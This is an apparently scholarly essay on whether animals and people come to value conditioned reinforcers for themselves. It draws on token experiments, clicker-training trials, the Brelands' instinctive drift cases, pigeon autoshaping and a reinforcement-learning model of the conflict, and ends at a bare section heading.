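Most animal experiments have used tokens that buy only one thing, whereas money buys almost anything. DeFulio and colleagues tried to create something closer to money by giving pigeons three kinds of token. Each token was a small light on the cage wall that the pigeon turned on by pecking. Green lights bought grain, red lights bought water, and white lights bought either.

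In an earlier part of the experiment with only one kind of token, the birds could save up to 12 before pecking for a chance to spend them. The number of pecks required for that chance ranged from one to 100. The birds saved more tokens when it was higher, which looks like hoarding but also gets them food or water with the fewest pecks. Suppose each token takes one peck to earn and the chance to spend takes 100. A bird that spends one token at a time makes 101 pecks per reward, not counting the peck that spends the token. A bird that saves 12 makes 112 pecks for 12 rewards, or about nine each.

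When the pigeons were short of water and could earn all three kinds, they earned more white tokens than red or green ones. DeFulio and colleagues describe this as the first lasting demonstration in animals of a generalised reinforcer, Skinner's term for rewards like money. But a white token could buy everything a red one could and grain as well, so a bird would have reason to prefer it even if it valued tokens only for what they bought.

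When the researchers then raised the price of one kind of token, the pigeons generally earned fewer of that kind and more of the alternative. White tokens and single-purpose tokens substituted for each other. Food and water tokens often rose or fell together, probably because food and water complement each other. Tan and Hackenberg (2015) also found that generalised tokens could substitute for other reinforcers. A red light that bought water would have been a poor replacement for a white light if the pigeons had wanted white lights for their own sake.

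Researchers have measured people's interest in tokens by increasing the work required to earn them until people stop. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities* reviews 31 recent experiments that used this general approach, some of which compared tokens with primary reinforcers. In a common version, each reward requires more work than the last, and the experimenter records the point at which the person gives up.

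A 2023 study in the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* used this method with participants with and without disabilities. It compared primary reinforcers, tokens paired with them, and unpaired tokens. The paired tokens could work as reinforcers, but less consistently than the primary ones. The unpaired tokens served as a control, like Wolfe's brass slugs, because people may work a little for any small object that someone hands them.

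Moher and colleagues gave adolescents with intellectual disabilities free access to a backup reinforcer before some sessions and restricted it before others, to find out what happens when people no longer want the reward. Hackenberg cites this work to argue that people are less likely to lose interest in generalised tokens after having plenty of one reward. Skinner predicted this in 1953, reasoning that people usually want at least one of the things a generalised token buys.

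A token that buys both food and water can still motivate an animal that is full, because it still buys water, and this is easily mistaken for valuing the token itself. The right test would be to give people plenty of everything the tokens can buy and see whether they still work harder for those tokens than for ones that never bought anything. This is nearly impossible with money, because people can always think of another use for it. It is therefore hard to know whether Mill's miser values money for itself or is saving for emergencies that never come.

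Hackenberg claims that people and animals value tokens more, and are more averse to losing them, when they have earned them than when they get them free. If earned and free tokens buy the same things, what they buy can't explain the difference. But this need not mean that the tokens are valued for themselves. The extra value may belong to the work that went into earning them. An animal may also treat an earned token, unlike a free one, as a sign that work is rewarded in its current situation.

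### When people stop getting tokens

In the 1960s Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin set up a token economy for long-term psychiatric patients at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. Patients earned tokens for looking after themselves and doing jobs, and exchanged them three times a day for things such as cigarettes, snacks and passes to leave the hospital. Most of the patients did much more of what the staff rewarded. Allen and Kupfer report that the experimenters used reversal designs, in which they removed the tokens, and confirmed that the improvement depended on them.

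Alan Kazdin and Richard Bootzin reviewed the early programmes in 1972 and found that removing tokens generally led people to return to their earlier behaviour, or close to it. This disappointed hospitals and schools that wanted lasting change. It is also evidence against a simple version of Allport's idea that practised means become ends, because it suggests that a patient who makes the bed every day for tokens doesn't necessarily come to care about having a tidy bed.

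But the result is little evidence of whether the patients had come to value the tokens for themselves. Whether they did or only wanted tokens to buy cigarettes, they would stop making their beds once the work no longer earned any tokens. To distinguish between these, the staff would have to keep handing out tokens for the same work but close the shop for good, which a hospital has little reason to try. A patient who valued the tokens for themselves would keep working even after learning that the shop wasn't going to reopen.

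The opposite result would be just as hard to interpret. Someone who keeps washing after the tokens stop may do so out of habit, or because other people have become friendlier. Teachers sometimes phase tokens out to help good behaviour continue without them. In one school programme from 1972, some classes earned tokens for good behaviour and others lost them for bad behaviour. Both methods reduced disruption and improved reading, with no significant difference between them. Instead of ending the tokens abruptly, the programme then had students rate their own behaviour, and disruption stayed low. The self-rating may have sustained the improvement, so we can't assume that the students would have behaved as well without it.

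Newer reviews provide better evidence that token economies work than of why they work. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 paper on reward learning and behaviour therapy, cites meta-analyses that found large average effects in classrooms. It also cites an evaluation that did not class token economies as a best practice because the studies had weaknesses in their methods, and a review in which only 18 of 96 articles fully described the main parts of their procedure. Without those details, readers often can't tell how participants earned tokens, when they could spend them or what they could buy. Readers need all three to work out what a participant had reason to expect from a token after the programme changed.

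## Trials of clicker training in dogs and horses

Clicker training is much simpler than a token economy, because one treat normally follows each click within a few seconds. Researchers have compared animals trained with clicks and food to animals trained with food alone, mainly to find out whether the click speeds up learning, and it usually doesn't. Whether the animals come to value the click itself is a separate question, and the best evidence comes from the few trials that continued after the food stopped.

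### How trainers use a clicker

Keller and Marian Breland founded a commercial training business, Animal Behavior Enterprises, in 1947, and Skinner's 1951 article introduced clicker training to the public. For decades, mostly professionals used it. Karen Pryor, who learned it from a manual by Ron Turner, helped popularize it, and it reached a wider audience in the early 1990s.

The trainer first "charges" the clicker by pairing it with food, and then uses it much as Skinner used his toy cricket. Pryor has suggested that two or three pairings are enough, though researchers have often used ten to twenty. According to *Function matters*, dog trainers typically phase out the click once the animal has learned the behaviour, and then give food only some of the time. Zoo trainers keep clicking but don't follow every click with food.

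Pryor proposed that a click marks the response, bridges the delay until the food arrives, and reinforces the response by itself. Williams tried to separate these three functions in his experiment with rats. Only the last could involve acquired value, since an animal that cared only about food could still use a click as a marker or a bridge.

Dorey and Cox object that trainers use terms such as "marker" differently from laboratory researchers. In the laboratory, a marker is a surprising event that follows both right and wrong responses, whereas a trainer's click is familiar and follows only right ones. They suggest that the click may also be a cue to collect food, which would save time because the dog is already on its way when the treat lands.

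Cronin (1980) tested whether a signal that follows a response merely marks it or also reinforces it. Pigeons got food a minute after pecking the correct key and nothing after pecking the wrong one. A correct peck immediately produced one colour, and another colour appeared just before the food. After a wrong peck, the colours came in the opposite order. If the colours had only marked the pecks, they should have had the same effect on pecking at either key. Instead, the birds pecked the wrong key more, because it immediately produced the colour that usually came just before food.

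The pigeons got less food as a result, so they seem to pass Test 4. But the one-minute delay made it hard for them to learn which key produced food, and they may have taken the colour as a sign that food was close.

Feng, Howell and Bennett (2016), in *How clicker training works*, concluded from laboratory studies that clicks probably act as reinforcers, provided trainers keep pairing them with food. Dorey and Cox replied that nobody had yet shown this in ordinary animal training.

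### Whether the click speeds up learning

In 2002 McCall and Burgin taught 48 horses to press a lever, with 90 trials over three days. Half got grain for pressing, and the other half heard a buzzer before the grain. The buzzer didn't help them learn. Two years later J. L. Williams and colleagues divided 60 horses into six groups and taught them to touch a traffic cone with their noses. Horses that heard a click before their food learned no faster than horses that got only food.

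Smith and Davis (2007), in *Clicker increases resistance to extinction but does not decrease training time*, tried the same task with 35 pet basenjis in their own homes. Eighteen dogs heard a click about a second before a piece of sausage arrived in their bowl, and 17 got the sausage without a click. The dogs had to touch the cone within five seconds of hearing "touch", ten times in a row. They took about 52 trials to learn this with the click and 62 without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). Smith and Davis reasonably reported no effect, but the study was too small to rule out a saving of one trial in six, which would be useful to a trainer.

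A spoken word might work as well as a click. In *Can clicker training facilitate conditioning in dogs?*, Chiandetti, Avella and colleagues (2016) taught 51 dogs to open a plastic bread box by pushing up its handle with their muzzles. One group of 17 got food with a click, another got food with the word "bravo", and the third got food alone. All the dogs learned, and the groups did not differ significantly in time or number of attempts. After a week, 48 dogs opened a slightly altered bread box and 45 opened a completely different box with a sliding door, again with no significant difference between groups.

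Dorey, Blandina and Udell (2020), in *Clicker training does not enhance learning in mixed-breed shelter puppies (Canis familiaris)*, taught 30 puppies to stay, using seven steps and up to 50 trials. Puppies that got only food progressed further than those that got a click and food (*p* = 0.004). When the researchers taught 60 puppies to wave, they found no difference between the groups.

The result for "stay" needed repeating because each group had only about ten puppies. *The click is not the trick* (Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues, 2021) reports three larger experiments with shelter puppies aged 8 to 22 weeks. Each compared food alone, food with a click, and food with the made-up word "chee".

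In the first experiment, 89 puppies learned to sit for longer and longer. Those that got only food sat for longer than those that heard "chee" (*p* = 0.01). The click group came in between and did not differ significantly from either. Gilchrist and colleagues checked a sample of videos to see whether the food-only puppies had got their food sooner, which might have explained the result, but they had waited slightly longer (3.1 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the click group).

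The second experiment tested whether clicks help when the animal is far from the trainer. Seventy-five puppies learned to touch a cone while the trainer moved up to nearly six metres away. In the third, 90 puppies had to pick out particular blocks from a row of five, a task where precise feedback should matter. Neither experiment found a significant difference between groups. All three experiments were large enough to detect medium-sized effects but could have missed small ones.

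The third experiment also tested Pryor's claim that clicks are intrinsically reinforcing because they activate what the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp called the SEEKING system, a brain circuit for eager anticipation. If so, puppies trained with clicks should have touched the blocks more often. They did not do so significantly (*p* = 0.12), although puppies eager for hot dog had plenty of reason to touch the blocks anyway.

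Some results favour the click. In a thesis that Pryor's company published on its website, Lindsay Wood reported that animals learned a complex behaviour better with a click than with a spoken marker. Piglets learned to fetch in fewer trials with a click than with a word, but those trained with the word did better when they had to choose which object to fetch. Neither comparison shows that a click is better than food alone. Dwarf goats learned shapes faster with a tone after correct choices than with water alone, but they also heard a different tone after mistakes, which could explain the improvement.

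Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues (2020), in *What's in a Click?*, reviewed 34 studies, including 16 with dogs and 10 with horses, and combined six of the 34 in a meta-analysis. They found a medium effect of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means that every result during training was better than every result before it. Because the comparison was with a period before any training, the score shows that training with clicks and food works, but not how much the clicks contributed.

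### What learning speed can tell us about value

Suppose a dog values a click for itself as much as a fifth of a treat. A correct response then earns the dog 1.2 treats' worth of reward instead of 1. Under the temporal-difference rule, this raises the response's final value, but the dog still learns the same proportion of that value on each trial. After ten trials, the response has reached 65% of its final value with or without the click. A real dog might try a little harder for 1.2 treats than for one, but the difference would be easy to miss in groups of 17 or even 30.

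The animals that got only food also had signals that it was coming. Some basenjis in both groups watched the trainer's hand move towards the bowl, and the dogs in the bread-box experiment could see the trainer bend down to deliver the food. These movements could have become conditioned reinforcers too. The trials therefore measured what a click adds to the signals a dog already has, which may be very little even if dogs value such signals.

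A click should help more when food is delayed. Smith and Davis cite laboratory experiments in which a signal sometimes sped up learning when food came 5 to 20 seconds later. But J. L. Williams and colleagues found no benefit in horses that heard a click 5 seconds before their food.

Learning speed can't show whether an animal has come to value the signal for itself. Even a large improvement could come from an animal that wants only food and learns from an early sign of it, as Williams's rats could have done.

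### When the food stopped

After the basenjis had learned to touch the cone, Smith and Davis rewarded only about half of the dogs' touches with food. Dogs in the click group heard a click only when a touch earned food. Smith and Davis then stopped giving food. They clicked for every touch in the click group and gave the other dogs nothing. They ended each dog's test once the dog had ignored ten cues in a row.

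The click group took about 41 trials to reach that point and the other group about 26 (*p* < 0.001). These totals presumably include the ten ignored cues, which would mean the dogs kept responding at least some of the time for about 31 trials in the click group and 16 in the other.

The most promising result for the click in the dog trials is that dogs that still heard it kept touching the cone longer after the food stopped. But, as in Bugelski's experiment with rats, less had changed for the animals that still heard the click. Chiandetti and colleagues point out that these dogs may have waited longer for food because they were still getting the signal for it. Smith and Davis acknowledge this too, and add that the click group had to learn both that touching the cone no longer brought food and that the click no longer meant food was coming.

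We can use the temporal-difference rule to estimate how much difference the extra lesson would make to a dog that doesn't value clicks for themselves at all. At the start of the test, touching the cone is worth about half a treat, because half the touches have earned food. A click is worth a whole treat, because food has always followed it. Suppose that the dog corrects a tenth of its error each time:

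| Touches without food | Value of touching if the dog hears nothing | Value of touching if the dog hears a click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 38 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With clicks, the value of touching rises at first, because every touch produces a click that used to be followed by food. If a dog gives up when the value falls to 0.09, it lasts 16 touches without clicks and 38 with them. If it corrects a fifth of its error each time, and still gives up after 16 touches without clicks, it lasts 29 with them. The basenjis lasted about 31 trials. This model is crude, partly because the dogs didn't touch the cone on every trial, but it shows that dogs interested only in sausage could have produced the whole difference.

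It matters more for Test 2 that the dogs in the click group also stopped. Each touch of the cone would still have earned them a click, and the cone was only a short walk away, but they eventually ignored ten cues in a row. Any value the click had for itself was too small to keep them working, or had disappeared along with their expectation of food.

The horse trials gave even less support to the idea that clicks prolong responding. J. L. Williams and colleagues trained two groups with clicks and food, then stopped the food and kept clicking for only one group. This is a fairer comparison than the basenji one because both groups had the same training. The horses that still heard clicks responded no more than those that didn't. McCall and Burgin's buzzer didn't prolong lever pressing either. Smith and Davis suggest that dogs and horses may differ, but they also cite an older experiment in which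 a signal had no effect on how quickly rats stopped responding.

McCall and Burgin then used the buzzer without grain to teach the horses to push a flap, a test that none of the dog trials included. Horses that had previously heard the buzzer with grain pushed the flap more than horses that hadn't, although Smith and Davis describe the benefit as brief. This result appears to satisfy Test 1.

Dorey and Cox are doubtful because the horses used their noses for both the flap and the lever and may have treated them as the same task. But both groups had learned to press the lever, so the similarity between the tasks can't explain why the groups differed unless the buzzer also reminded one group of its earlier training.

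The buzzer's later effect on flap pushing may not show that it had lasting value, even though the horses had already heard it without grain when the experimenters stopped rewarding lever presses. An animal's expectation of food can return after a break or in a new situation, and the new flap gave the horses good reason to find out whether the buzzer meant grain again.

### Clicking without a treat

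Trainers disagree about whether to give a treat after every click. Patricia McConnell, who writes about dog behaviour, describes a talk in which Simon Gadbois, who trains scent-detection dogs, argued against doing so. He said that anticipation is a stronger motivation for animals to learn than eating is, so trainers should often click without feeding. He also asked why trainers should keep using food if the click has become as powerful.

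Pryor and another well-known trainer, Ken Ramirez, give a treat after every click. One of McConnell's readers compared a click without a treat to a slot machine that flashes and rings without paying out, which gamblers would soon decide was broken. Another reader, Jessica Hekman, had watched sea lion trainers say "good" after a correct response and only sometimes follow it with fish. The trainers justified this by citing the power of intermittent reinforcement.

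Gadbois cited a study in which cats touched an object that sometimes brought a reward more often than one that always did. The study doesn't show that an animal will welcome a click with no food after it, because it concerns how often a response earns a reward. Trainers who feed after every click can vary that too, by clicking for only some correct responses.

In *Some detrimental effects of conditioned reinforcement on the maintenance of dog behavior*, Peiris and colleagues (2022) switched two dogs between a condition in which food followed every click and one in which it followed only some clicks. When some clicks came without food, the dogs performed the trained behaviour less reliably and less accurately, and its form changed. They also more often refused to cooperate and did more things the trainer didn't want.

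A dog that valued clicks for themselves should have got at least a little pleasure from clicks that came without food. Before we conclude that these dogs didn't, we need to know whether they were also getting less food for their work. In an abstract reprinted in *Science Speaks Volumes*, Kalafut, Lamancusa and Rosales-Ruiz planned a comparison that avoids this problem. Their dogs would always get food after every second correct response, but would hear a click either after every correct response or only after those that earned food. Any change in the dogs' behaviour would have to come from the extra click.

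An extra click could still do harm for a reason unrelated to its value. Peiris and colleagues attribute their results to the click's role as a cue. A dog that has learned to look for food after a click will stop what it is doing, find nothing, and have to start again, and it might do this even if it liked the sound.

The study also does not amount to Test 2, because food still followed some of the clicks and the dogs never had reason to stop expecting it. But it is evidence against Gadbois's suggestion that a well-trained click can substitute for food, at least for these two dogs.

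## Animals that cling to the token and lose the food

The dogs in the clicker trials gave up on clicks that no longer brought food. Some of the animals that Keller and Marian Breland trained for shows seemed to do the reverse, holding on to tokens they could have exchanged for food and going hungry. They handled the tokens like food, and later experiments suggest that they could not stop themselves. That is different from preferring the tokens to food, so these animals may not pass Test 4 as they first appear to, even though they look more like Mill's miser than any others in this literature.

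### Raccoons, pigs and chickens

Breland and Breland (1961), in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, described training a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for a piggy-bank display. It easily learned to pick up a coin for food. When it also had to drop the coin into the box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. The Brelands then required two coins for each food reward, and the raccoon spent seconds or even minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing got worse even though it brought no food, and the Brelands abandoned the display.

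The Brelands' pigs had to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, usually four or five for one helping of food. They did this quickly at first, but over weeks or months they slowed down because they kept dropping the coin on the way, rooting at it and tossing it in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet. The Brelands wondered whether the pigs were not hungry enough, but making them much hungrier did not help, and the pigs ended up working too slowly to earn a day's food.

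In another exhibit, a chicken pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule with a toy inside. The capsule rolled down a slide, and the chicken got food for knocking it off the end to the customer, which took one or two pecks. About one chicken in five started grabbing the capsules, dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor. Some did this with more than half of their capsules.

The chickens almost always began seizing the capsules when these started to roll. They had already earned food by pecking motionless capsules, which is the kind of history that makes a conditioned reinforcer, but they had shown no tendency to seize them. If that history had made the chickens value the capsules for themselves, it is hard to see why they would want only moving ones. They may have seized rolling capsules because those look more like insects.

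The Brelands also trained chickens to play baseball. A chicken pulled a loop to swing a toy bat, and if the ball hit the back fence, food arrived at the far end of the cage. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball, pecking it in every direction. The chickens had never been able to reach the ball before, so food cannot have previously reinforced this behavior.

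These are case reports from the Brelands' business, which had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. The Brelands picked their examples "more or less at random" from many failures. The cases show that animals sometimes cling to tokens, but they don't show how often, except that most of the capsule chickens did their job. There was only one raccoon. The paper has no comparison animals, such as pigs that carried coins for water, and no week-to-week measurements. These gaps matter most for judging the effect of hunger, because the pigs were getting slower anyway and might have become just as slow on full rations.

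Still, the Brelands had no obvious reason to exaggerate. They made their living from reliable performances, and the failures counted against a theory they had spent years applying. In a 2001 interview, posted with the paper by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland said that they had never meant to abandon operant conditioning, although Skinner at first thought they had.

### From instinctive drift to signals for food

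The Brelands called the pattern instinctive drift. Each animal was doing something its species does to get food. Raccoons rub the shells off crayfish, pigs root, and chickens break open seed pods and kill grubs. The Brelands proposed that when a trained action is close to a strong instinct, the instinct gradually takes over, even if the animal then gets its food late or not at all. They ruled out laziness as an explanation because the animals were working harder and waiting longer than they needed to.

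Instinctive drift describes the direction of the change but does not explain why a wooden coin set off rooting. The later explanation is that the coin had become a signal for food. Each coin came shortly before a meal, so the Brelands were unintentionally running a Pavlovian experiment. Animals treat a signal for food in some of the ways they treat food itself.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, grouped the Brelands' cases with other examples of food-related behaviour that appears before food arrives. They gave four pigeons grain every 12 seconds, or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, whatever the birds did. All four came to peck at the wall around the feeder in the last seconds before food. But Skinner had argued that a bird in this situation repeats whatever it happened to be doing when food came, which should produce a different habit in each bird.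 One bird had first settled on putting its head in the feeder just before food. Pecking replaced this after the timing of the food changed, even though food had been arriving at the right moment to strengthen the earlier habit.

The kind of behaviour also depends on the reward. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment by Peterson and colleagues in which a lever slid into a rat's cage for 15 seconds before each reward. Rats that got food licked and gnawed the lever, while rats that got pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain mostly sniffed and pawed it. A cached value can't explain this difference, because a single number for how good the lever is doesn't determine whether a rat gnaws or sniffs. The rats must have connected the lever with the particular reward, or with the behaviour that goes with it. They also touched the lever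 less once the rewards stopped, as we would expect if they treated it as a signal.

Laboratory rats have shown a problem similar to the raccoon's. In 1978 Boakes and colleagues trained rats to drop ball bearings down a hole for food, and the rats began mouthing and holding the bearings instead of letting them go. In 1982 Timberlake and colleagues rolled ball bearings past rats shortly before feeding them. The rats seized and chewed the bearings even though they didn't have to touch them to get food. This supports the Pavlovian explanation over the idea that an animal clings to a token because it had to handle it to get food.

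### Pigeons that peck away their grain

As the first section described, Brown and Jenkins lit a key before giving pigeons grain, and nearly all the birds pecked the key. Psychologists call this autoshaping. Chance rewards might explain why a bird kept pecking but not why it pecked the first time, so Brown and Jenkins looked at first pecks. They found that birds did not reliably start pecking if the light came after the grain or was unrelated to it.

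Williams and Williams (1969) lit a key for six seconds and then gave a bird grain, unless the bird pecked the key, which turned off the light and cancelled the grain. All ten birds trained under this rule from the beginning started pecking, and nine kept it up. Other birds, which had previously earned grain by pecking, pecked slightly less after the rule changed but continued for more than 1,000 trials. This persistence is known as negative automaintenance. In an earlier experiment by Sheffield, a dog called Vicki similarly kept salivating at a signal through 800 trials in which salivating cancelled her food.

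Hearst and Jenkins (1974) used distance, rather than a rule, to make pigeons lose food by pecking a light. They put the light in a long box, well away from the feeder, and made the grain available for only a few seconds. The pigeons ran to the light, pecked it and hurried back, often too late to eat, although they could have had all the grain by staying at the feeder.

The size of the effect varies. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that one of Williams and Williams's birds collected more than 90% of its grain. In a later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues, pigeons mostly learned not to peck, and the remaining pecks were no more frequent than after ordinary extinction. Sanabria's group left the light on for the full time even when a bird pecked, which might have affected the result.

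In *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (1972), Barry Schwartz tested whether a conditioned reinforcer kept pigeons pecking. In the original procedure, the key light went out just before each meal, so the light going out might have become rewarding, and a peck also turned it off. Schwartz kept the key lit until the grain was gone, so that darkness now signalled the end of the meal. For two of his four pigeons, a peck still turned the light off, and they pecked on 50% and 47% of trials. For the other two, a peck had no effect on the light during the six-second trial, and they pecked on 66% and 65%. Most of the birds in the original experiment had pecked less than any of these four, so the light going out was not what kept them pecking.

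Schwartz's procedure also bears on whether the pigeons valued the light itself. A bird that didn't peck got ten seconds of light, including four while it ate, whereas a bird that pecked got no grain and at most six seconds of light. A pigeon that wanted both the light and the grain should therefore not have pecked. Test 4 requires an animal to give up food to get the signal, and these pigeons didn't do that. Since pecking lost them both food and light, the pecking was what they had come to value for itself, if anything was.

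### What the pigeons would and would not peck

In another of Williams and Williams's experiments, a second key lit up at the same time as the first. Pecking the first key cancelled the grain, but pecking the second had no effect on it. The birds mostly pecked the second key, and when the experimenters swapped the two keys, the birds soon swapped as well. They behaved as if they wanted to peck but preferred to do it where they would lose less food.

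However, the harmless key was also the better signal of food. Grain came on every trial unless the bird pecked the other key, and pecking the harmless one made no difference. Lesaint and colleagues built a computer model in which each key gains value when food follows and loses it when food doesn't, and the simulated pigeons switched keys without comparing how much food each choice would lose them. The researchers tuned the model by hand to reproduce the general pattern, so it shows that this explanation could work, but not that it is correct.

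*Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973) reports an experiment in which one key colour signalled grain, another signalled a shock, and a peck cancelled whichever was coming. The pigeons pecked the grain colour and lost the grain, but they did not peck the shock colour and so were shocked. If they had simply liked pecking lit keys, they would have pecked both. Fear may have stopped them from pecking before a shock, but even then their pecking would have depended more on what the light predicted than on what a peck achieved.

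Failure to notice that pecking lost them food is a poor explanation for why the pigeons kept pecking. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams showed each bird red lights, on which pecking cancelled the grain, and white lights, on which pecking made no difference. They arranged for grain to follow the two colours equally often. The birds' behaviour was sensitive to the rule on red trials, but they still pecked.

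Part of the reason may be that pigeons make different kinds of pecks. In *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* (1972), Schwartz and Williams separated pecks by how long the beak stayed on the key. Changing which pecks earned food changed how often the birds made long pecks, but not short ones. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks are part of how pigeons normally feed and that food triggers them directly. If so, rewarding a bird for not pecking could reduce its long pecks without affecting its short ones.

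### Rats that go to the lever

Sign-trackers, which go to the lever, and goal-trackers, which go to the food cup, learn equally well that the lever signals food. Pearce, Fuchs and Keller (2022), in *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks*, attribute the difference in behavior to incentive salience, which makes a signal attractive and wanted. Such a signal draws the animal's attention, the animal will work to get it, and its presence makes the animal seek rewards more eagerly. Pearce and colleagues add that sign-trackers will approach and handle the signal even if they lose food by doing so.

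Working to get the signal is the most important of these properties here, because it is harder to dismiss as automatic. Meyer, Cogan and Robinson trained rats with a lever and a tone together as the signal for food, then let them poke their noses into a port to produce one or the other. The results, published in a *Correction* (2014) to their paper, show that the rats poked more for the lever than for the tone, and that sign-trackers poked more for the lever than goal-trackers did. Reflexive gnawing cannot explain this, because poking a port is a different action from handling a lever, and sign-trackers seem to want the lever to come out.

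The two kinds of rat did not differ in how hard they worked for the tone. If sign-trackers generally came to value means as ends, we would expect them to work harder for the tone too, but they worked harder than the other rats only for a signal they could get hold of. In an experiment by Cleland and Davey, rats approached a light that came before food, but went to the food cup when the signal was a clicker. A dog can't grasp a trainer's click, which may be why trainers don't report dogs clinging to the click as the raccoon clung to its coins.

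The same rat can be a sign-tracker with one lever and a goal-tracker with another. Patitucci, Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats*, trained 32 rats with two levers, one paired with food pellets and the other with sugar water. Each rat's preference for the lever or the food well was stable across blocks of training with the same lever, but it did not predict the rat's preference with the other lever. In a second experiment, the rats that found sugar water tastiest, judging by how they licked it, were more likely to go to the food well and less likely to go to the lever. If liking for the sugar had simply passed to the lever, these rats should have been the most attracted to it.

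### A model of the conflict

Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, turned the Pavlovian explanation into a model of the pigeon with the costly key. The bird learns from experience what pecking and holding back are each worth. It also has an innate urge to peck, and the more food it has come to expect when the key lights up, the stronger the urge is. The chance that it holds back is:

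*P*(hold back) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(*q*ₕ − *q*ₚ) − ω*v*])

Here *q*ₕ is the learned value of holding back, *q*ₚ is the learned value of pecking, and *v* is the average amount of food per trial. The weight ω runs from 0, for a bird with no innate urge, to 1, for a bird driven only by innate urge. The function σ turns the total into a probability, with a total of zero giving 50%, and μ sets how strongly the bird favours the action with the higher score.

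If a meal is worth 1, the bird eventually learns that *q*ₕ is 1 and *q*ₚ is 0, and the average *v* settles at the proportion of trials on which the bird holds back. When μ is 5, a bird with no innate urge (ω = 0) pecks on fewer than 1% of trials. The rate rises to about 5% at ω = 0.2, exactly 50% at ω = 2/3, and about 62% at ω = 0.8. Schwartz's pigeons pecked on 47% to 66% of trials, which corresponds to an ω between about 0.64 and 0.85.

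The urge to peck also weakens when the bird pecks a lot, because the bird then gets little food and *v* falls. As it holds back more often, it gets more food and the urge grows again. This may be why so many pigeons kept pecking, but only some of the time.

The match is weak support for the model because we can choose ω to fit almost any level of pecking. Varying hunger is a better test. Dayan and colleagues did not simulate hunger, but we can add it by changing how much a meal is worth. We can then compare their pigeon with one that has no innate urge and values a peck for itself, at 1.1 times the worth of an ordinary meal. I chose these values so that the two birds behave alike at ordinary hunger.

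| Worth of a meal | Trials with a peck: innate urge (ω = 0.8) | Trials with a peck: pecking valued for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (less hungry) | 58% | 95% |
| 1 (ordinary hunger) | 62% | 62% |
| 2 (hungrier) | 66% | 1% |

The bird that values pecking for itself almost stops when it gets hungrier, because each peck loses it food that it now wants much more. The bird with the innate urge pecks slightly more, because the urge grows as the food becomes more valuable. Its learned reason to hold back grows too, but at this value of ω the urge is stronger.

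The Brelands' pigs behaved more like the second kind of animal, the one driven by an urge that food creates. If rooting at the coins had been an end with a fixed value, severe hunger should have made the pigs take them straight to the bank. The Brelands reported that hunger made the behavior worse. Even if we discount that report because the pigs were already slowing down, hunger clearly did not produce the expected improvement.

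Patitucci and colleagues found that letting rats fill up on sugar water reduced their visits to the food well but not their handling of the lever. If the attraction of the lever depends on how much a rat wants the food, both should have fallen. However, the rats had only one test while full, and they got no sugar water during it. The pigs had many hungry days on which coins led to food, so they had time to learn what a coin was worth when they were very hungry. Dayan and colleagues say that researchers disagree about whether Pavlovian values change with hunger immediately or only after new experience. The table assumes that the learning has already happened.

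The model may also explain why the pigs worked well for weeks before they went wrong. Dayan and colleagues suggest that an animal new to a task thinks ahead, so it can foresee what it would lose by dawdling and avoid it. With practice, the animal acts out of habit and stops thinking ahead, so it is less able to restrain the urge. They propose testing this by damaging the brain areas that support each kind of control.

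### Wanting the coin and being unable to let go

Dayan and colleagues think the innate system has the same goal as the rest of the animal, getting food, but only a few fixed ways of achieving it, mainly going towards good things and away from bad ones. These usually work, because food in the wild rarely retreats when an animal approaches it.

Losing food by staying with a signal is not good evidence that an animal values the signal more than the food, because animals can also lose food when they can't stop heading straight for it. In Hershberger (1986), chicks had to run away from visible food to reach it, and they couldn't learn to do so. Köhler had earlier described dogs facing food on the other side of a curved fence. When released at a distance, they ran around the fence and ate, but when released up close, they ran straight at the food and got nothing.

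People have a milder version of the problem. Lesaint and colleagues cite an experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues in which many participants found it hard to learn to earn a reward by doing nothing. We would not normally say that someone who presses a button too early wanted to press it more than they wanted the prize.

The raccoon is a harder case than the pigeons because it did keep the coins it clung to. We might say it wanted the coins, and an urge strong enough to delay a meal is at least close to wanting. In an unpublished draft, *Liking versus Wanting*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that the "wantings" neuroscientists study are really goals or intentions, and that an animal can acquire a new goal, pursued for its own sake, without expecting anything good from reaching it. On that view, rubbing coins could have become a goal in itself for the raccoon, even if it got nothing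 from doing so.

But such an end would still depend on food. The raccoon rubbed the coins as it would rub a crayfish, presumably because coins came before meals. Allport's retired sailor, by contrast, craves the sea itself, regardless of what it once earned him, and does not respond to it as he would to food. Wolfe's chimpanzees generally spent their chips when they could, so a token's link with food doesn't make every animal cling to it.

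To find out whether the raccoon wanted its coins, an experimenter could let it choose, while hungry, between a cord that delivered a coin it could keep but not exchange and a cord that delivered food. Pulling cords isn't part of how raccoons handle crayfish, and no coin would be within reach to trigger the rubbing until after the raccoon had chosen. If it kept choosing the coin once it knew what each cord did, it would pass Test 4. The rats that poked their noses to bring out the lever come closest to this, but they didn't have to give up any food.

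## Mathematical results on intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning

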